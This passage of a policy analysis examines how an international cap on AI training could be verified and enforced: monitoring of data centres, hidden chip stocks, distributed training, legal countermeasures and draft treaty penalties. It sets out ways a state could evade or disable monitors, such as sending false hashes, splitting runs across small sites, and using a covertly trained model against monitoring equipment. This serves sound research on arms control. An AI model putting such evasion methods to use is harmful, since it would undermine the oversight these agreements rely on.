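In most of these cases the government was also retaliating for something. North Korea had lost its fuel oil shipments in 2002, and in 2009 the Security Council had just condemned its rocket launch. Iran acted once around the time of a censure and again after an air war. This makes obstruction weaker evidence of a secret dash for a weapon. It also complicates plans that begin with small penalties, because the first penalty may lead the violator to expel the monitors, leaving the responder to judge the later steps with much less information.

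### The promise not to interfere

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with part of this problem by treaty. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, usually called SALT I. Under both, each side would check the other with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, radars and listening posts, instead of inspectors.

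Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the interim agreement are nearly identical. In both, each side promised to use its technical means in keeping with international law, not to interfere with the other's, and not to deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded verification. Normal construction practices could continue, so neither side had to leave its shipyards uncovered.

Both governments largely kept the promise not to interfere because breaking it would have hurt them. Either could have responded to an attack on its satellites by attacking the other's. Some of the same satellites warned of missile launches, so blinding them could have looked like the start of a nuclear war. Without satellite pictures, each would also have had to assume the worst about the other's arsenal and build more weapons. The promise about concealment was kept less well, and American officials complained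 for years that the Soviet Union was encrypting data from its missile tests.

The clause banned interference with monitoring but did not ban the means of interfering, and the Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons until 1982. Monitoring survived because neither side chose to attack it, so it was less secure than if neither side had been able to.

The ABM Treaty also created a commission where the two sides could raise complaints, including about unintended interference. A 1975 incident showed why this was useful. American satellites over the Soviet Union detected intense infrared light, and press reports alleged that Soviet lasers had blinded the satellites. American analysts concluded that the light came from fires along broken gas pipelines.

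A training cap could include the same clause, extended to cover chips, cables and inspectors. Interference would then be a violation in itself, so a responder would not have to prove that it was hiding a covert run. Reciprocity would also help, since each country would host the other's devices and could lose its own access if it interfered with them. But that loss matters only to a government that still expects to need monitoring next year. A Soviet leader who blinded American satellites would still have faced the American arsenal, whereas a violator close to a decisive lead might not care what happened to the agreement.

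### Whether AI would strengthen the strike

So far, these attacks on monitoring have required little more than cutting wires and ordering monitors to leave. Quietly falsifying data or disabling command networks abroad would require skilled hackers, and AI systems now do some of that work. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

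*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. It found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On one simulated network, the model completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

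The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help secure software, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

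Monitoring equipment for a training cap ought to resemble curl more than ordinary office software, because it could run a small amount of code that both sides had examined for years. Britain's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up over its predecessors, but the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June, and a cap signed some years from now would face much better attackers than either model.

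Defenders can use the same models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. In the simple formula from the worked game, *s* = M/(M + A), AI raises both the responder's protective capacity, M, and the violator's capacity to strike, A. If the two start out equal and AI doubles A while M stays the same, *s* falls from 0.5 to 0.33, below the 0.444 that deterrence requires. M has to grow by at least 60% to keep *s* at 0.444. That may be easy for a network whose owner can install a repair overnight, but it is much harder for monitoring chips sealed inside a rival's data centre, where every repair needs the consent of a government that might be planning to cheat.

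A covert run could also make the violator a better attacker before it finished. Under a cap, both sides would have similar permitted models at first. Halfway through a hidden run, the violator might have a model that outperformed all of them, and could use it against the monitors in the final weeks. Such help would make Davidson's defector, who prepares to disable locks, networks and nearby forces together, more plausible. But the violator would have to reach that stage undetected without the new model's help.

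### Could AI disarm a nuclear responder?

Attacking a nuclear power's command networks would be reckless as long as that power could retaliate. Some theorists think advanced AI could remove the risk of retaliation by finding and destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons, as Rodriguez explains when introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. If they are right, the penalty for striking first, K in the worked game, could collapse.

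Winter-Levy and Lalwani share Fearon's scepticism. Patell and Guest cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani, among others, for the view that a decisive advantage would require a demanding set of technical conditions.

Pimpale (2026) replies in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could change the balance. Which view is right depends partly on how large the lead becomes. Countermeasures such as decoys and quieter submarines work best when the defender understands what the attacker can do, and a defender several years behind might not understand this. A hidden run lasting some months seems unlikely to produce so large a lead by itself, but it could if the new model then sped up AI research as much as Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

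Surviving nuclear forces make a violent attack on the responder very dangerous, but that only partly protects a training cap. They don't help inspectors whose visas have expired, and few leaders would threaten nuclear war to get them readmitted.

Doubts about survival can also make responders behave more dangerously. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, finds that nuclear states confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. A responder that feared losing its command networks might automate more of its decisions. That would protect the response from a first strike, but it would also expose it to false alarms, which were already a problem for automatic enforcement under MACD.

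### Making monitoring harder to disable

An obvious precaution is to have more monitors, of different kinds and in different places. Suppose a violator has a 50% chance of secretly defeating any one channel, such as chip readings or satellite images. With four independent channels, its chance of defeating them all is about 6%. If there is also a 10% chance that all four share a fatal flaw, the total rises to about 16%, and adding more channels with that flaw can't bring it below 10%. Designs from different countries, running different software, would therefore help more than spare copies of a single device.

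Using several kinds of monitoring costs more than duplicating one kind, and it brings more foreigners and foreign equipment into sensitive buildings. In Gan's example, the countries would not pay for enough spare monitoring to survive losing half of it, even at the start of a pause. Intelligence sources add variety without further intrusion, but a government may be unable to show others what its sources found without exposing those sources.

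Sending readings abroad continuously would protect the record of what happened before a strike. The IAEA recounts that inspectors leaving Yongbyon managed to carry out the tapes and video cards from 15 cameras while about a hundred North Koreans looked on. An agreement shouldn't depend on the violator allowing this. But continuous transmission gives the other side possibly sensitive data, so the host would want a say in what the devices send.

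Barnett proposes that new chips carry a tamper-resistant device and work only while their location can be verified. A violator could not then hide a working chip of this kind just by stopping it from reporting its location. However, honest users' computers would also stop whenever the system failed, and older chips would lack the device.

Having several responders makes it harder to paralyse them all, but the rules for acting together matter as much as the number. If three states each have a 50% chance of responding to a violation, independently of one another, the chance that at least one acts is 87.5%. If all three must agree before any of them acts, the chance of a response is 12.5%. The Security Council is closer to the second arrangement whenever the violator has an ally with a veto. The 2015 Iran deal avoided this problem with automatic penalties. UN sanctions returned in 2025, but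 inspectors did not. Letting each state act alone also makes a mistaken response more likely. If each of the three had a 5% chance of misreading an innocent outage as an attack, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%.

A rule that treated loss of signal as a violation would have to allow for innocent faults. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 data centres and each loses signal through an innocent fault once every five years. That makes 40 losses a year. If the rule required five sites to lose signal in the same week, independent faults would trigger it about once in 16 years. But a violator could then cut off four sites a week without penalty, and one solar storm or severed cable might trigger the rule by cutting off dozens.

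Five silent sites would still not prove that a strike had happened. If the responder had put the chance of a strike in any given week at 0.1%, and thought a strike would silence that many sites half the time, it should now put the chance at about 30%. That is too low for a full-strength response in the worked game, which needed 40%, and far too low to end Gan's pause, which needed 79%. But it is high enough for the partial restart described earlier, which was worth doing at 20% because a false alarm did little harm.

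The responder could then ask to inspect the silent sites. If a violator would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent state 10%, a refusal would raise the estimated chance of a violation to about 79%, just enough to end the pause. But Iraq shut inspectors out in 1998 without having the weapons they were looking for, and Iran has cited the danger of further attack as a reason to refuse them. If innocent states refused 30% of the time, the estimate would reach only 56%. The responder would then have to choose between waiting and a full restart, which would have a 44% chance of punishing a state that had kept its word.

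## Would a covert run be found in time?

Even monitors that nobody attacks can miss a covert run, or discover it only after the violator has its model. Their chances of finding it in time depend on where the violator trains. It could misuse a declared data centre, where inspectors know about the chips and have to work out what they are computing, or gather chips at a secret site, which somebody would have to find first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) separates these two tasks, and a method that works well for one may be useless for the other.

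### Checking declared data centres

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, describe six layers of verification. Each could provide largely independent evidence, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their activity for confidential analysis | A supplier might have built in a back door, and older chips may need replacing |
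| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show roughly how much computing a site did, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work to see if it adds up | The reruns need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Everyone involved may be loyal |
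| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

The three layers that rely on people can also help find secret sites, and states could start using them with little preparation. The technical layers are less ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that a state could evade these layers until researchers make substantial progress.

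*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes one design for network taps. A tap copies the data passing between chips and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The other country receives only the hashes, while the data centre's owner keeps the data. Later, the other country picks some hashes at random, and the owner must load the matching data into a computer with no outside connection. That computer checks the work and reports only what the two countries have agreed to disclose.

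Inspectors can check sparsely because a training run involves so much computation. If a covert run consisted of 50,000 separate jobs and inspectors checked one job in 10,000, the chance of missing them all would be about 0.7%, assuming a check always recognised an illicit job.

A violator could not avoid detection by switching off the taps, because the hashes would stop arriving. It would have to send convincing false hashes for months, and one failure could expose it, though it could practise in secret on a copy of the equipment. Innocent faults, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, would also cause mismatches, so the two countries would need to agree on how to tell faults from cheating. Cankaya leaves open both how to do this and how much hidden computing would matter.

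This design has not been built yet. In July 2026 Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Simpler measures could start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, notes that inspectors could immediately start checking where chips are if the host let them in. If monitors still could not tell what a site was doing, they could insist that its owner cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this a reliable last resort, because a monitored site has all its chips in one place. Cutting the power would be expensive,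 but the option makes declared data centres easier to police than undeclared ones.

### Looking for secret sites

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They look for each measure's enforcement breaking point, the size of run or facility below which the measure stops working. The search for undeclared chips breaks down first, because small secret sites look like ordinary buildings. Inspectors can follow new chips, which come from a few factories, however low the limit is.

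The table shows how the outward signs fade. The last column applies the earlier formula to the same run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer might see | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling system | 90 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 2.5 years |
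| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 25 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 250 years |

The estimate that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 MW comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested an automatic classifier. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, which is the range Barnett gives for training a frontier model.

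Electricity records provide another clue because data centres draw a steady load day and night, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 MW. Monitors would also have to get the records from a utility that the violator might control. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace.

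Training takes longer at a smaller site, which gives monitors more time to find it. Suppose monitors average 0.2 detections a month at a site with 100,000 chips and 0.03 at one with 10,000. By the formula in Gan's model, they would have a 45% chance of finding the larger site during its 90-day run and a 59% chance of finding the smaller one during its 900-day run.

Informers may be the best hope of finding a well-hidden site, since people have to build, supply and run it. If 500 people knew about a six-month run, and each had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the probability that at least one would report it before it ended would be about 92%. If careful staff selection cut each person's yearly chance to 0.1%, the probability would be 22%. These estimates are based on each person deciding independently, which is optimistic in a country where one arrest would frighten everyone else.

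### How many chips could a state hide?

A secret site needs chips that nobody is tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the rest to "other" owners. Many chips in this last group are not missing, since Epoch AI says it includes dozens of smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects. After allowing for such owners, Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

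Chips can go missing through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. Tracing individual shipments is slow. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only about $13.4 million in total.

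Outsiders are also unsure how many chips China has in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A Chinese declaration could be off by a million H100-equivalents and still look plausible. Under an agreement, American inspectors could check sales records and visit sites that export control officials cannot, but they would still have to find any chips that were unrecorded or falsely recorded.

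Plan A's team is more confident. In its scenario, as described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), chip declarations begin with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year they cover every company with more than about 2,800. Around 1% of sales remain untraced, and satellite images later reveal half of those chips. The two governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest. Alexander is slightly more cautious, estimating that the two sides could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

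A small percentage can still be a large number of chips. In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents beneath a hydroelectric power station, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, the site would need around 500 MW, though newer chips would use less. The site could complete the run in the table in about 18 days.

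Kokotajlo argues that a hidden project would be too slow because it would have much less computing power. About half of the 200 million would be doing AI research, which gives the open projects an advantage of 200 to one. If ten times more computing power makes progress three times faster, as Kokotajlo has guessed, the hidden project would need about 13 years to match one year of open progress. It would need about 41 years if ten times more computing power makes progress five times faster, and about five years if it only doubles the speed. The 13-year and 41-year estimates fit Alexander's report that even with the full 1.5%, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

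This reassurance depends on the open projects continuing to advance. If every declared data centre stopped training, a hidden project with 500,000 chips would be the only one making progress. The comparison also assumes that few important discoveries reach the hidden project, although Plan A requires companies to publish most of their research.

According to the scenario's estimate, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its part competently. Members of the team behind the scenario had different intuitions, and substantial uncertainty remains. The team also thinks hidden projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI systems had taken over most AI research.

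They give a covert project less than a 10% chance of winning in this branch and conclude that it would not be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that slowing the United States could be reason enough for China to sign the agreement and cheat. The slowdown is a good reason to sign in bad faith but a weaker reason to start a covert run, because China would also get the slowdown by complying, and cheating could end it if somebody found the site.

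The share that goes missing may change as production grows. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If 1% of those escaped tracking, a violator would gain 20,000 in three months, twice the number at which satellite detection starts to become difficult. But chips already smuggled make up a smaller part of the world's stock each year. Governments could therefore reduce the problem by tracking new chips before agreeing on a cap.

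### Training across many small sites

A violator might avoid large buildings altogether by splitting training across distant sites. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported a Google DeepMind method that trains one model across distant data centres with about 100 times less bandwidth. Each site works on a different part of the training data and shares its results with the others. Clark pointed out that much AI policy relies on watching large data centres, so methods like this weaken that policy.

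MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tests a proposed agreement against training distributed across small groups of chips. The agreement would make states register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would also cover chips in different places if they were working together or if the links between them were faster than 25 gigabits per second. But an evader could divide thousands of chips into groups below the registration limit and use slower links between them. If inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

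A MIRI researcher built a simulator to estimate how well such a network could train. It extrapolates from published results of smaller experiments to sizes that nobody has tried. In response to the results, MIRI added a memory limit to the registration rule, which now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes (the amount in 16 H100s) of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. An evader can therefore put fewer chips at each site. According to the simulation, this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites.

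The higher cost might not stop a government that expected a decisive advantage, but the number of sites would make the run hard to hide. MIRI expects an evader to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. If there were 20,000 sites and each had a one in 10,000 chance of being discovered in a year, the chance of at least one being discovered that year would be about 86%.

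But finding one site would not be enough, because a site with only 16 chips would be legal. Inspectors would need to connect it to the others, and the evader could disguise its traffic. MIRI relies on surprise inspections and informers to make that connection, and thinks the whole operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. This seems reasonable for a run lasting a year or more. Even if the operation were discovered, a responder that had planned to sabotage one building would face thousands of them.

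### Falling costs and fixed limits

Any fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which specify limits. The strictest bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the two loosest ban it above 10<sup>27</sup>.

A low limit would stay effective for longer but is much harder to police. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 H100s could pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 290 days, so monitors would have to find machines that fit in a shipping container. Passing 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take 10,000 H100s about eight years. Satellites have a fair chance of finding a site that size, but a few years of research might let a developer train a dangerous model without reaching that limit.

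Better methods also shorten the time monitors have to search. By Barnett's estimates, one year of progress would cut the 900-day run to between 15 and 300 days. If monitors still averaged 0.03 findings a month, their chance of finding the site before the run finished would fall from 59% to between 1.5% and 26%.

States could lower the limit every year, but each reduction would bring more buildings into the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW. If inspectors wrongly suspected one in a thousand of 5 million such businesses, they would have 5,000 innocent sites to visit.

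The alternative is to slow the research. Plan A restricts some new algorithms, and one reader of *AI 2040* wanted governments to go further by stopping researchers from sharing their discoveries. Another reader asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments then learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Each could use it in secret, and counting chips would no longer reveal who had cheated. The agreement would survive only if both governments were too afraid of the AI to build it. Alexander accepts a similar limit. He thinks rivals who do not trust each other can no longer make a deal once a dangerous model needs only computers a university can afford.

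### What monitoring gives away

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to reassure a rival can also help it prepare for war. Sometimes no level of openness is acceptable to both sides.

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks applies this argument to AI. It begins with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

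A missile silo is easier to inspect than a fermenter because it is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and a visit to the factory may reveal valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. A large data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but the same chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and a military programme.

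To check a training run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how the chips connect and how heavily the owner uses them. They could also learn from the answers how fast the inspected state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites matter to its armed forces. Better AI makes this risk worse, because analysts could use it to combine harmless-looking records with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival might infer from the same records ten years later.

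The article proposes "filterability" as a test for any monitoring system. The inspected country should be able to confirm what monitors collected, kept and disclosed, and the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. Cankaya's hashes are an attempt to do this. The article says it is still conjecture whether such a system would work against a hostile state. *Verification for International AI Governance* expresses hope that early research can reduce the security concerns, but it predicts severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

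States that fear a first strike have even more reason to limit what they reveal. In the worked game, a violator that strikes expects a payoff of 8 − 20*q*′*s*, as long as the response is still credible. Suppose a fairly closed regime has a 70% chance of detecting a run after a strike (*q*′) and keeps 60% of its capacity to respond (*s*). The violator then expects −0.4 and complies. A more open regime might raise the chance of detection to 90%, but the extra information could also help the violator choose its targets. If that reduced the remaining capacity to 42%, the violator would expect +0.44 and strike despite the better detection.

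Declaring the addresses of the largest data centres carries little risk, because satellites can already find them. Sharing records of power failures and repairs is more dangerous, because a rival could learn which equipment would be hardest to replace. The responder can also keep its own sources secret. The Washington think tank IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing without a rival's cooperation.

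Fear of attack also gives honest states a reason to hide chips. A state that planned to answer cheating by restarting its own training might want a reserve that its rival could not find and destroy, much as nuclear powers hide submarines. Hiding a submarine doesn't break a limit on the number of submarines, but a hidden cluster can carry out the training that a cap forbids. The state could keep its reserve switched off and let inspectors seal it, but then the inspectors would know where it was. If it kept the location secret and its rival found the chips, it would have to persuade a frightened rival that it had never turned them on.

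## Would a state carry out a proportionate response?

Even if inspectors find a covert run in time, the responder must still decide what to do. Suppose they discover it with two months left, and the responder's forces still work. The violator might accept a mild penalty, such as trade restrictions, to get its model, and it might not believe a threat of a severe one. To deter cheating, a penalty must outweigh the violator's gain without harming the responder so much that its leaders wouldn't impose it. A responder that breaks international law may also lose allies it needs.

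### Responses short of force

When a state breaks a treaty, the states it has injured may take countermeasures, which are acts that would be illegal if not for the earlier breach, such as suspending a trade agreement with the violator. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but according to the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in 2002 treated their rule on proportionality as customary law, which binds states generally.

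Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only to make the violator stop and repair the harm, not to punish it, and should choose measures it can reverse. Article 50 rules out the use of force. Under Article 51, countermeasures must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. The injured state normally has to demand compliance, announce its plans and offer to negotiate, and it must stop once the violator has complied.

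A response can be proportionate without being equal. In the 1970s France stopped an American airline from switching to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the west coast of the United States. The United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles in response. An arbitration tribunal accepted the suspension, although it hurt the French carrier rather more than France's action had hurt the American one, because the dispute also involved an important principle of American aviation policy. The International Court of Justice was stricter with Czechoslovakia, which diverted the Danube after Hungary refused to finish a joint dam project. Hungary had broken the two countries' treaty, but the court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

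If a covertly trained AI hasn't been used against anyone, the training harms the other parties mainly by making it dangerous for them to keep limiting their own. Their simplest lawful response is to stop limiting it. The International Law Commission considered a countermeasure more likely to be proportionate if it concerned the same obligation as the breach, or a closely related one. The law of treaties also lets parties suspend an agreement after a serious breach, without relying on countermeasures. Trade restrictions that break no international obligation are unfriendly but lawful, so the limits on countermeasures don't apply to them.

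The commission also foresaw that a violator might try to disable the response, for example by hurriedly withdrawing its money from the injured state's banks. Article 52 therefore allows urgent countermeasures, such as a temporary freeze on assets, before any notice. By analogy, a responder that feared an attack on its networks might briefly suspend some of the violator's chips without warning. But a state that takes countermeasures over a breach that never happened has itself broken the law, which is a serious risk for a responder whose only evidence is an unexplained outage.

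### When the responder could use force

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other unless the target consents, the Security Council authorises it, or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Self-defence must be necessary, meaning nothing milder would work, and proportionate, which lawyers usually judge by what it takes to end the attack. A state defending itself against an armed attack may therefore do more damage than it has suffered.

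In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about open competition. A cap would make secret training illegal, but violating it would still not be an armed attack. It would, however, give rivals a clear right to take countermeasures, which they would probably lack under the sabotage regime of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), which has no treaty. Corn and Jensen also think states could corrupt a rival's training data without using force in the legal sense. Carefully designed sabotage like this might be lawful, though some of it could count as illegal coercion.

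The best argument for treating a covert run as an imminent attack is that the responder may have no later chance to stop it. Israel argued similarly when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, saying it had to act before the reactor held nuclear fuel because a later attack could have spread radiation over Baghdad. The Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing. Some governments have since accepted that a state may act at its last opportunity to prevent an attack. However, they assume the enemy intends to attack, and a state training a model may not have decided what to do with it.

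An attack on the monitors or the responder can change this answer.

| Violator's act | Likely legal status | Response it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in secret | Breach of the agreement | Countermeasures without force |
| Expels inspectors | Breach, if the agreement guarantees access | Countermeasures without force |
| Falsifies readings on its own territory | Breach, if the agreement bans interference | Countermeasures without force |
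| Hacks the responder's command networks | Disputed, unless the effects resemble those of a physical attack | Countermeasures, perhaps force |
| Bombs the responder's bases | Armed attack | Force in self-defence |

Hacking is the least settled case. According to Lawfare, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to a state's digital infrastructure violates international law, whatever its effects. Other governments have not gone as far. A responding state that had rejected the strict view to protect its own spying would be in a weak position to invoke it after a quiet intrusion.

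Even after an armed attack, the responder would have to justify bombing a training site as self-defence. It could argue that the violator had attacked to protect the site and would attack again. Once fighting had begun, the law of armed conflict would also apply. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* explains that, under this law, a data centre with both civilian and military uses may be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The violator's data centres would therefore be easier to attack lawfully after a violent first strike than if the violator had only cancelled visas.

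### How large a penalty is enough?

In the worked game, the cost of responding stayed at 4 however large the penalty was. In practice a harsher penalty usually costs the responder more, because it gives up more trade or risks a wider war. Suppose a penalty of size L costs the responder

1 + 0.3L

A penalty of 10 then costs 4, as before. The other values are unchanged, and still hypothetical.

A restoring response cancels the violator's gain and does nothing more, so L is 0. It never deters a quiet run at 60% detection, because the violator loses nothing if caught and keeps a gain of 10 if not:

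0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 0 = +4

Suppose a quiet run gains the violator 10 if undetected, and a proportionate response only cancels that gain. At 60% detection, the expected gain is still 4, and only certain detection would reduce it to zero. A punitive response imposes a further loss, L. To deter the run at 60% detection, L must be at least 4/0.6, or about 6.7. Better monitoring reduces the penalty needed, and at 80% detection 2.5 is enough.

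The penalty must also deter a first strike and remain worth imposing afterwards. These conditions are

L ≥ 8/(0.9s) − 10 and L ≤ (10s − 1)/0.3

The table combines them with the minimum of 6.7 for a quiet run.

| Surviving capacity (s) | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest credible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 13.3 |
| 0.43 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| 0.3 | 19.6 | 6.7 |

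With 70% of its capacity left, the responder can choose any penalty from about 6.7 to 20. At 30%, no penalty works. Deterrence would require a penalty of 19.6, but the responder would lose 6.9 by imposing it and avert a loss of only 3. The range of workable penalties disappears when capacity falls to about 43%, barely below the 44% needed when the penalty was fixed at 10, so adjusting the penalty is a poor substitute for protecting the responder's forces.

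The result at 30% depends on what determines the responder's losses. If they depended only on the damage it actually inflicted, penalties of up to 22.2 would be credible, leaving a narrow range above 19.6. That assumption might fit sanctions, since a half-enforced embargo costs the responder roughly half as much. It fits missile strikes poorly, because even a failed attack can start a war.

Breaking the law can also shrink the range. Suppose the responder loses a further 2 in support if its response is unlawful. At *s* = 0.5, the largest credible penalty then falls from 13.3 to 6.7, which is less than the 7.8 needed to deter.

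A ban on punishment seems to make deterrence impossible in this game only because the game assigns compliance a value of zero. In Gan's model, the violator values the pause and loses it when its rival restarts, so a lawful response that destroys nothing still leaves the violator worse off. An agreement can have the same effect by giving its members something to lose, such as access to new chips.

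### A draft ladder of enforcement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), all at MIRI, wrote out the enforcement clauses for a cap in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same clauses but a different governing council.

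A state that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The council can then call an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, officials may watch the site and search anyone leaving. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator surrender AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the drafters call Protective Actions.

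Protective Actions include sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They are a last resort, so except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking state must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government, and it must stop once the threat has gone.

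Most arms agreements don't state such threats. Scher and colleagues included theirs in the text because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone knows the consequences. Written rules also let them limit how states use force. They want military action available because some leaders might wrongly expect a recklessly built superintelligence to benefit them.

Their council would begin with only the United States and China and could order an inspection only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. The treaty published with the book has a council of 15 that approves inspections by majority vote, so a suspected violator could not block one alone. But a great power might refuse to join a body that could outvote it.

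Neither draft makes a state wait for the council before using force. Any party with "credible evidence" may act, and the council reviews the action afterwards. This protects the responder from a veto, but it exposes an innocent state to attack over bad intelligence, with only the later review to discourage mistakes.

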